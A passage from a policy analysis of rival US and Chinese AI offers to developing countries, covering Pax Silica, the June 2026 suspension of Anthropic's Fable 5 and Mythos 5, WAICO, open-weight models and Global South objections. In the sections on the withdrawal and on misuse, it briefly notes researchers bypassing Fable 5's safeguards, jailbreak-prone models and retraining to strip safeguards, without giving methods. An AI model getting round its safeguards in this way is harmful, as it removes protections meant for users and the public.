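In New Delhi, Kratsios announced several additions to the programme. Under the National Champions Initiative, Commerce will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the package it puts together for that country. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a Tech Prosperity Corps (or Tech Corps), a branch of the Peace Corps that will send technical volunteers to help public services use AI. To help with the cost, the US Treasury is launching a fund at the World Bank, and American agencies such as the Export-Import Bank and the International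 Development Finance Corporation have new financing programmes.

These initiatives address real problems. Kratsios named finance and a lack of technical skill as the two extra barriers that developing countries face, and few people in those countries would disagree. But neither the speech nor the White House announcement gives an amount for any of the funds, so it's impossible to tell whether they would pay for a few pilot projects or for national infrastructure. The volunteers' help is also temporary. A local company in the National Champions Initiative gets a place in a package that Commerce designs, which could bring it customers but would also tie its products to American suppliers.

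The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, identifies American export controls as a more basic difficulty because they limit the country's ability to deliver full-stack exports. Under the November rule, for example, a Brazilian or Indonesian company that wants to buy American chips now has to get a licence from the same department that runs the export programme.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that want secure supply chains for AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes its purpose as reducing dependence on China.

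Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India joined at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the technology policy think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August.

By then, 35 countries had also signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, though some belong to both groups. It appears to be the text that MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported on in June, in which countries commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The statement is hard to reconcile with the rejection of global governance, because dozens of governments signing a common statement about how they will regulate AI is a form of international governance, even if Washington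 chose the forum and the subject.

Developing countries that join can hope for investment and a place in the supply chain. Those with minerals risk ending up exporting ore and importing AI. The Asia Society suggests that South-East Asian countries could get better terms by negotiating as a bloc. They could ask for processing plants as well as mines, for technology transfer, and for advance notice before Washington restricts their access to frontier models.

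Membership doesn't guarantee access to chips. Singapore was a founding signatory, and eleven months later the Commerce Department listed it among five countries with a high risk of diversion.

### "Real AI sovereignty"

Kratsios's New Delhi speech is the fullest explanation of why a developing country should accept the US proposals. He argues that people in different countries need different things from AI, so each country should govern it for itself. He considers international bodies too concerned with speculative risks, and argues that a focus on safety protects established companies from competition and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". Washington has also voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI.

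Kratsios then redefines "real AI sovereignty" as owning top-quality technology, using it to help one's own people and deciding one's own future. He argues that a country should adopt the best available parts of the stack now, while its companies develop their own, instead of waiting until it can build everything itself. "They build it; it's yours," he says of the infrastructure that American companies will put up.

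He is right that no country can build the whole stack alone, since even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. His argument about established companies is weaker. Large companies can find safety rules easier to comply with than small ones do, but a handful of American companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and buying the American stack would hardly reduce their dominance. The speech also presents American AI as an alternative to "imposing global standards", while the Action Plan calls for spreading American standards "throughout the world".

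The case for buying American AI is still strong, mainly because it is available sooner. A hospital system that needs AI in 2027 can't wait for its country to build a chip industry, and it would struggle to get enough Chinese hardware because Huawei can produce so little. Developing countries that hold out for technological independence could miss years of better diagnosis or teaching, and they may never achieve it.

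The best public models are American, with a lead of about three months on Raschka's measure. That gap probably doesn't matter for translating farming advice, but it could matter for defending a bank against hackers who have the latest tools.

Kratsios's third selling point is control over data. An American company can build a data centre inside the buyer's borders, and cryptographic protection can stop outsiders from reading sensitive information. Local storage alone is not enough, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to demand data that American companies control abroad. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, though, the company has nothing readable to hand over, so control of the keys probably matters more to a government negotiating a contract than the data centre's location.

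None of this helps if the supplier, or the supplier's government, can switch the service off.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Four months after the New Delhi speech, the US government did that. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations that used it to find and fix security flaws, as part of a programme called Project Glasswing.

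On 12 June, the US government used export control powers to issue an order to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

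The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem. But if its tests are right, the order stopped British hospitals from using Fable 5 without denying anyone this particular capability.

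Foreign users lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days, until 1 July, and customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services may have waited longer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported at the time that they could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Most foreign users therefore had to go back to a slightly older model, which was a nuisance, but few could have come to depend on Fable 5 after only three days with it.

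The loss was more serious for organisations using Mythos 5 for cyber defence. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Project Glasswing includes roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones. It announced the next day that Mythos 5 was back, but didn't specify whether every foreign partner had it. American defenders therefore had the strongest tool available at least four days before foreign ones.

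The precedent matters more than the 18-day shutdown itself. The order took effect immediately, gave no specific reasons and made no exception for allies, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first time Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI. Politicians in Britain, France, Finland and Germany responded by calling for more AI of their own, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* made the same case for India.

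Two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first give its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

In the government's defense, these were security measures, officials lifted the order quickly, and Americans also lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic has since agreed to give the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, which should make another sudden withdrawal less likely. But foreign customers have no part in that arrangement, and they may now have to wait longer for new models.

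The objection that supply can be cut applies more to some parts of the stack than to others. If a country owns its data centre and has downloaded an open-weight model, an order to Anthropic doesn't affect it, and no one can recall the chips, though Washington can refuse to sell replacements. The risk is greatest for closed models that run on the developer's servers, which are also the models where the American lead is clearest. China leads in open-weight models, which a country can download and keep.

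Kratsios promises both the best technology and ownership, but these promises mostly apply to different products. A developing country can rent the best American models, which are closed, or own weaker open ones. It might reasonably do both, using a closed model for everyday work and keeping an open one ready for essential services.

### Trump's position in autumn 2026

Trump's own remarks on AI have varied. In September, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the United States far behind China.

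Taken literally, that condition allows quite a lot of regulation, since a delay of a month or two would not use up the American lead. But Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The new licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand took effect the same day.

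## What China proposes

The Chinese government also wants developing countries to build on its technology. It offers them membership of an international organisation, training, and AI models that anyone can download, whereas the United States mostly offers deals to one country at a time.

### From the 2023 Initiative to the 2025 Action Plan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the same month that Washington tightened its chip export controls. The initiative is a short list of principles, including that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. China also opposed "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that disrupt supply chains. The text doesn't name the United States, but those lines are clearly about export controls. Other principles are that AI should stay under human control, that riskier systems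 need more testing, and that the UN should discuss setting up an institution to govern AI.

China and Zambia chair the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which runs seminars and events at the UN. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) puts the group's membership at eighty countries and UN entities. China also sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024.

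In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Its thirteen points cover topics including safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. The two plans differ most on the UN. The American plan criticizes the work on AI of several bodies, including the UN, while the Chinese plan calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI.

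Basu's explanation is that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN. "Control" seems too strong a word for the General Assembly, where China has one of 193 votes. A simpler explanation is that developing countries hold most of the votes there, and China already negotiates alongside them.

American cuts have made China's task easier. As Basu notes, the Trump administration has reduced the State Department's staff for cyber diplomacy. At the start of 2026, it also left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their cyber skills.

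### WAICO

Li proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same Shanghai conference. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea that November. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) repeats an open invitation from June to join the organization. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

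*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the UN Charter and has the vague aim of keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, is more specific. It says WAICO will harmonise technical standards, help different countries' systems work together and support open-source AI. Neither account lists military AI among WAICO's tasks or mentions any power to inspect a model or limit what a company may build.

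More countries signed at the end of July, and by November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). IDSA, an Indian defence think tank, counts 39 in *China’s AI Diplomacy and the Global South*. The table shows 26 of the founding members. Their names come from the foreign ministry, RCC, Chatham House, TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), Addamah's *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (2026), and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

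| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| East and South-East Asia | China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia | Brunei, Vietnam |
| Central and South Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | – |
| Middle East | – | Iran |
| Africa | Ethiopia, Senegal, South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
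| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

India is not among the named signatories, and IDSA notes that no Western power has joined. Chatham House describes all 29 of the first signatories as countries of the Global South, although one of them is Russia, which the term does not usually cover. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are also among the five countries that Washington singled out for chip licences in November, though the stated reason was smuggling, not WAICO.

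The founding agreement sets up a Council, where the members make decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of all members are present. They must first try to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision.

With 38 members, the Council would need a quorum of 26, and 18 of those could outvote the other eight. China seems to have one vote, like every other member, and no veto, so on paper its partners could overrule it. They have less say over American export controls, which the Commerce Department can change on its own.

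Funding may matter more than votes in WAICO. Veronika Blablová pointed out in August that little was known about the organization's funding, in comments for the Central European think tank CEIAS (*China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, 2026). If China ends up paying most of the budget, the other members will probably hesitate to outvote it.

After signing the agreement, governments still have to approve it at home. China's legislature did so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first founder to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement by 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. That month, EconoTimes described WAICO as still preparing to become fully operational.

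### Free models, training and regional centres

Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference where Xi launched WAICO. At the time, K3 ranked behind only two of Anthropic's models on one independent index, and it cost much less to run than the leading American models. Chatham House argues that China's plans for AI governance would get little attention without models this good.

Xi used the conference to urge countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. At a later meeting in Chengdu, ministers from across the Asia-Pacific joined China in calling for the promotion of open-source models, IDSA reports. Beijing's argument is that open models keep a few companies and countries from monopolising the benefits of AI. (Whether that makes them a public good is a separate question.)

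A government can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but it still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model fills 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 H100 GPUs, and running it takes more. Many users will therefore rent access to K3 from a cloud company, which brings back the risk of being cut off. Smaller Chinese models, including some in Alibaba's Qwen family, run on much cheaper machines and may be more useful to a health ministry with a tight budget.

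China also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. Divided evenly among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, they would come to fewer than 40 per country. That could be enough to train many of the officials who will write a small country's AI rules, though not to create a national AI workforce.

China plans new cooperation centres to help countries use AI. Its partners would be BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and four regional bodies: the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Latin American and Caribbean group CELAC. Some of this work began before WAICO. A China-BRICS centre opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and China set up one with ASEAN later that year. China also has a joint AI centre with Laos, and has signed agreements with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar on research labs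 and the use of AI in industry.

These groupings let China work with countries that have not joined WAICO. India, for example, belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a text in which the organisation's leaders agree to coordinate their AI rules and technical standards while respecting national sovereignty. They also want to use the group's association of banks to support AI projects, though only "on a voluntary basis".

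Blablová suspects that WAICO mostly brings together things China was already doing with individual countries. That looks right so far, because the training, the centres and the AI weather-warning system that Xi announced could all have gone ahead without a treaty. WAICO could still make a difference if it gives members a say in where the centres go and what they teach.

### How norms could spread through technology

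Blablová thinks Chinese norms may spread less through documents than through the models and infrastructure that countries install. On this view, most commentary on WAICO may have the wrong starting point, because it treats the organization as a place to negotiate rules.

Suppose an education ministry builds a tutoring service on a Chinese model. Basu warns that such a model might automatically censor material on topics such as the right to protest, wherever it runs. Pupils would then get answers shaped by Chinese censorship rules that their own government had not chosen. The service's developers would also get used to Chinese tools and technical standards, which would make the next Chinese product easier to adopt. A Chinese observer quoted by IDSA expects widely used Chinese models to become the "mother ship" for everything built on them.

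Training can spread norms too. In Suzhou, students from Indonesia and Laos learn about industrial automation "along with the Chinese perspective on AI" (Mbachu, 2026, *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions*). The United States similarly sponsors courses based on American technology in Burkina Faso. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, another of the CEIAS experts, argues that an organisation like WAICO can gradually change what officials regard as good practice by training them and putting them in touch with each other.

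The record of earlier Chinese technology gives some reason to worry less about this. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines took part in China's Digital Silk Road, a programme for exporting networks and other digital infrastructure. But IDSA cites reports that these countries based their digital rules on their own political traditions and on EU and UN norms. Basu similarly attributes the global spread of internet censorship mainly to domestic politics, and notes that democracies such as India and Indonesia also sometimes shut down the internet.

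Language models could turn out differently from mobile networks, though, because chatbots answer questions about history and politics. A country can keep its own laws and still have a censored model in its schools.

### Objections to the Chinese offer

#### Censorship and state control

Caster's main objection is to "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state decides how to run its own part of the internet. He argues that in practice it leaves information to state control and ignores international human rights law. The principle also affects who makes the rules. Companies, engineers and campaign groups take part in much of internet governance alongside governments, but China prefers forums where governments decide, and only states are members of WAICO.

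Many governments like the idea of sovereignty because it protects them from foreign criticism, but it does not protect their citizens. A journalist in a country that censors the press gains nothing from a rule that outsiders should respect that country's choices. Chatham House similarly points out that Xi's promise to keep AI under human control effectively means, in China, control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

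The censorship inside models is easier to deal with, at least when the models are open. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects taboo in China. Any country with enough skilled engineers could do the same, or pay someone else to. The poorest countries are the least able to do this, and a government that censors its citizens may not want to.

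#### Dependence on Chinese infrastructure

Huawei and other Chinese companies already supply important parts of the AI stacks of several countries in South-East Asia, Africa and Latin America. Basu argues that this gives Beijing leverage over how these countries use the technology, and mentions allegations that Chinese equipment contains backdoors for spying. Chinese products are still popular because they are often cheaper and quicker to install than Western ones.

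The objection that Chinese technology creates dependence is much stronger for hardware than for models. Replacing a national network takes years, but an open-weight model can be moved to another company's servers, including ones with American chips. Huawei also can't make many customers dependent on its AI chips while it produces so few of them. For the next few years, a lot of Chinese AI abroad will probably run on Nvidia hardware, so its users will also be exposed to US export controls.

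#### Misuse

Blablová cites studies finding that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak (make them ignore their safety rules) than comparable Western ones, but she gives no figures for the difference. Western models can be jailbroken too, as when Amazon researchers got past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

A bigger difference is that Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline, but Moonshot can't recall copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, as Perplexity did to remove R1's censorship. The same is true of American open-weight models, but China has made open weights central to its diplomacy.

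In Shanghai, Xi called for technological monitoring and emergency response systems to make AI more secure. Those systems could work for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, but they would do little about a model on a criminal's computer in another country. Being able to run a model on its own computers protects a developing country from having its AI switched off, but it also prevents anyone from switching off a dangerous model.

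How much this matters depends on what the models can do. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 found it far behind the strongest American models at hacking, which limits the damage for now. Even if this model is harmless enough to give away, the next one may not be. Blablová sees an opportunity for WAICO to encourage its members to demand stricter safety testing of Chinese models.

#### Whether the supply will last

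Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the third CEIAS expert, thinks the main risk is commercial. If anyone can run a model, its developer can't charge much for it. Chinese AI companies also compete so fiercely that they push down each other's profits, a pattern known in China as *neijuan*, or "involution". They may eventually run out of money to build new models.

A country that has come to rely on free Chinese models has reason to worry that the supply could end. However, the Chinese state can subsidise the labs, and companies like Alibaba can make money from cloud services rather than from the models themselves. China also has dozens of developers, so the failure of one would not end the supply.

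The Chinese government could end foreign downloads of the country's models, and the reported talks about restricting such downloads are the most serious challenge to China's offer. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, adds that Beijing may also limit transfers of important training data abroad. Nobody has announced a ban on downloads. A ban would be less abrupt than Washington's order to Anthropic in June, because existing copies would keep working, but at the pace of the past three years, a country relying on them would be well behind within months.

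WAICO doesn't appear to protect its members from this. Its stated functions require it to support open-source AI, but that doesn't commit it to keeping any particular model available. Members would gain more from a promise of advance notice of restrictions, which the Asia Society also suggests South-East Asian countries ask of the United States.

### Does China reject the race?

Xi says AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Taken at face value, this rejects the framing of AI as a race, particularly the idea that one country's gain is another's loss.

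China's actions fit that less well. García Herrero thinks its strategy is to make open-weight systems the global default and so take market share and pricing power from American companies. David Sacks wants the same dominance for the United States. China is also competing over political values, by promoting cyber sovereignty in the UN and elsewhere. There is little reason to doubt that Beijing is competing, except in the race for a decisive military or technological advantage.

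China competes partly by rejecting the framing of AI as a race. This message appeals to governments that don't want to choose a side. It also suits China, which is behind in chips and closed models and so has good reason to argue that nobody should dominate. WAICO could also help China at the UN. Basu expects China to use the organisation to agree positions with other members before UN negotiations, and its 38 countries make up about a fifth of the General Assembly.

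The offer can still be useful. A clinic that uses a free Chinese model to translate patient records benefits whatever Beijing's motives are. But the motives help predict how long the offer will last. Giving models away is a good way for a follower to win users from a leader that charges for them. If Chinese models caught up completely, their developers would have more reason to charge, and the government would have more reason to keep the best ones at home.

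A government that had really given up on the race would probably also accept some limits on its own companies. WAICO's voting rules might let the other members propose such limits, but nothing in its stated functions suggests that China expects them to.

Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing, even though many used its products and attended its seminars. Two months later, 29 countries signed up to WAICO. Joining doesn't mean they have adopted China's view of AI or will stop buying from the United States. Indonesia, a founding member, hosts a Microsoft cloud region.

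## Why developing countries reject the two-power framing

In July 2026, just over a week before the founding of WAICO, governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Uruguay's delegation spoke for the Group of 77 and China. The group's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue".

Governments using that phrase would judge a rule by whether it helps countries teach children, treat patients and create jobs, instead of asking who is ahead.

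Developing countries make five main arguments against the two-power framing: they had no say in the rules, the race framing gets priorities wrong, joining a camp makes them dependent, AI companies take more from them than they give back, and they can get better deals by refusing to choose a side. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

### The Group of 77's statement

The group asks for long-term support for universities, regulators and research centres instead of isolated training courses, and for money to pay for it. It also asks that the Dialogue produce practical partnerships and that UN bodies coordinate their work on AI.

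The group claims that the next divide will be over "access to the capacity to shape technology". Anyone in Montevideo with a phone can use an American or Chinese chatbot, but Uruguay has almost no influence over what the chatbot can do or how its developer tests it. Washington and Beijing mostly offer access to the technology, and more of it wouldn't give Uruguay more influence.

The statement is weakest on money. The group asks for "voluntary financing options", which would not oblige any government to pay, and it names no sum or deadline. The South Centre, a Geneva-based research organisation whose members are developing countries, went further at the same meeting. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for mandatory technology transfer and a Global Fund on AI.

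The group doesn't mention military AI, export controls or the race itself. It warns that AI governance will fail if it is "shaped only by those who already possess the greatest technological capabilities". That description fits China as well as the United States, but China could agree to the warning because the group names nobody.

The Atlantic Council thinks China uses the Group of 77 to promote its own model of AI governance. The group's demand for "full respect for national sovereignty" suits Beijing. But former colonies had their own reasons to care about sovereignty long before AI, so the wording the group shares with China doesn't show that China wrote the demand.

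### Brazil, India, Kenya and the African Union

Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has been the most outspoken leader. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he said that when a few control algorithms and digital infrastructure, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination" (Dias, *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, 2026). Two days later, he presented closer ties with India as a way to avoid "a new Cold War between major powers" (Government of Brazil, *President Lula's Press Statement during the State Visit to India*, 2026).

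Brazil's President Lula wants the UN to lead AI governance. ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* reports that he said neither China's planned AI organisation, WAICO, nor the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7, could replace the UN. Brazil still signed the WAICO agreement five months later.

India, the host, is more comfortable with American leadership and seems to mind it less than being left out. The Embassy of India in Brasília says the summits began with "frontier risks" in Britain in 2023 and have broadened since. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) credits India with putting the concerns of the Global South at the core of the New Delhi meeting. But India also joined the American-led Pax Silica there, and Dias notes that the summit's final declaration mentioned neither multilateralism nor the UN.

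Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, argues that Africa's digital future depends on controlling AI infrastructure, not just having access to it, according to Daily Monitor's *Kenya's Tech Envoy Urges Africa to Build AI Capabilities for True Sovereignty* (2026). Kenya often acts separately from its neighbours. Opoku points out in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* that it is the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and People Daily criticised Kenya's absence from a 2025 African declaration on AI signed in Kigali.

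African governments want independence in AI, and they are seeking help from one of the world's largest AI companies to achieve it. On 16 April 2026, the African Union's Peace and Security Council called for Africa to "shape and control its AI technology" and to coordinate its positions in international talks (Digital Policy Alert, *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two months earlier, the African Union (2026) had announced a partnership with Google to advance the continent's "sovereign AI".

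### Exclusion: rules without a say

The first argument is that people should have a say in rules that affect them, and that most countries have had little say in the rules for AI. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) extends this argument to how AI is built and tested.

The most quoted evidence is in the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The report examines seven initiatives: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the Council of Europe's convention. It finds that 118 countries (equivalent to about 61% of the UN's membership), mostly in the Global South, are party to none of them.

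The count comes from a UN advisory body's work in 2024, so it predates both Pax Silica and WAICO. Participation looks much better in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, which reports that 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva. However, Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) explains that the Dialogue is not a regulatory body. Most countries can now join the discussion, but it doesn't produce binding rules.

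The figure of 118 shows that these countries were absent from the seven initiatives, but not that anyone is imposing rules on them. None of the initiatives binds a country that hasn't joined it, so the figure proves less than people who quote it tend to assume.

Rules that one country makes alone are better evidence. Since November 2026, a Brazilian company has needed an American licence to buy advanced chips, and Brazil's government had no vote on that requirement. Private rules could have similar effects. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by AI companies. The body would vet frontier models before they reached the American market. Nigerians would then use models that had passed tests designed for Americans, with no guarantee that anyone had checked how safely the models behave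 in Hausa or Yoruba.

Developing countries' absence can also affect which problems get attention. UNCTAD cites environmental damage from mining for AI hardware and poor working conditions in the factories that make it. But attending doesn't guarantee influence, as Brazil found in New Delhi.

A universal forum would not control the two powers either. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China, and that technical cooperation among other countries is more promising. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on a minimum that would include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. A Ghanaian company could then test its product once and use the results in several countries. That would be useful, but it would not give developing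 countries a say over frontier AI.

### Priorities: what the race leaves out

Governments that judge AI policy by who is ahead will spend their limited money and attention on chips, frontier models and military uses. Most developing countries would gain more from internet connections, reliable electricity and trained staff. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the July conference in Shanghai that a third of humanity is still offline and that many developing countries get "just a trickle" of AI investment, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

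Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, find that governments in the Global South increasingly see AI as a practical tool for development and public services. For example, PlantVillage Nuru, developed by researchers at Penn State University, helps Kenyan farmers diagnose diseases in crops such as cassava. A farmer can benefit from this without the world's best model if she has a phone, a correct diagnosis and an affordable way to deal with the disease.

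But poor countries need security too. Criminals with AI can attack a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Boston, and the Nairobi hospital probably has fewer people to defend it. If one power gained a decisive military advantage through AI, that would matter more to Kenya than any farming app. The race has also helped development in some ways, since Chinese companies give their models away partly to win users from American companies.

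The Group of 77 doesn't have a good answer to the security point. In its statement, the group endorses safe AI and human oversight in one short paragraph, then asks for help putting these principles into practice. The statement doesn't mention AI-assisted hacking or loss of control over AI systems.

Racing can make a disaster more likely, as the Armstrong model shows, and countries outside the race would share the damage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the US-China contest has already held back an international framework for AI safety. Developing countries therefore have both economic and security reasons to object to the race. They can welcome companies competing to offer cheaper models and still oppose governments treating safety tests as a handicap.

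### Dependence: what joining a camp costs

The third argument is that joining a camp is a bad trade. A country buys one side's technology, adopts its standards and perhaps turns down the other side's offers. In return it gets AI that the supplier's government can cut off. Washington's order to Anthropic in June showed how quickly this can happen, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting downloads of Chinese models.

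Dependence on foreign AI can limit a government even if nobody cuts off its access. Guilherme Schneider, in Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, imagines a Latin American government that buys cameras, facial recognition and crime-prediction software from a foreign consortium on generous credit. A few years later, campaigners ask how often the system identifies the wrong person. Officials reply that the code is a trade secret. If they press the supplier, they risk losing financing, technical support and software updates. Any buyer of a closed system with a long contract could end up in this position.

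One could object that every country, even the United States, depends on others. A non-aligned country still relies on foreign suppliers, just more of them, and a loyal ally might get a more reliable supply.

The June order counts against that last point, because it made no exception for allies. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) reports that Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think even Britain and Germany depend on the "whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing" for access to advanced AI. Dependence is riskier still for a country like Togo, which has little that the United States or China needs in return.

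A second supplier helps only if the country can switch. It needs data in a format that both systems can read, staff who know how to use both, and a contract it can end. All of this costs money, which is why the poorest countries often end up with one supplier whatever their foreign policy. The argument for a second supplier is therefore a good reason to avoid exclusive deals, but a weaker reason for each country to build its own AI from scratch.

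Governments don't always follow their own advice. Dias cites a study finding that Brazil's public sector spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years. After his speech about domination, Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the meeting ended with a promise to "deepen the partnership".

### Extraction: who does the work and who gets the money

The next argument is about fairness, since poorer countries supply data, minerals and cheap labour for AI while most of the profits go elsewhere. In New Delhi, Lula said conglomerates were taking Brazilians' data "without equivalent return". Campaign groups from across the Global South put the argument more strongly in a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital rights organisation. They say AI has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" and blame American and Chinese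 companies alike. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that they want "a South-led AI paradigm" instead.

The clearest evidence concerns labour. Chen and Sukhatme describe in *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* how Kenyan workers labelled descriptions of child abuse, bestiality and murder to help OpenAI build a safety system for ChatGPT. Time magazine reported in 2023 that these workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover managers, benefits and buildings. Even so, the workers received a small share of what OpenAI paid for their work and a tiny share of what ChatGPT later earned.

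The figures for the wider economy are shakier. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) repeats an estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion, or 11%, going to the 6.8 billion people of the Global South, who make up over four-fifths of humanity. But the $15.7 trillion comes from a 2017 forecast by the accountancy firm PwC, which expected China alone to gain $7 trillion. The $1.7 trillion therefore excludes China, while the 6.8 billion people must include it. The forecast also predates ChatGPT by five years. Developing countries may well get a small share, but we can't tell how small from this estimate.

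Critics complain that AI companies take poor countries' data. They also complain, as Chen and Sukhatme also do, that models work badly in these countries because developers use too little of their data. These complaints are in tension, because if a model can barely write Hausa, its developer can't have gained much from Hausa speakers' data.

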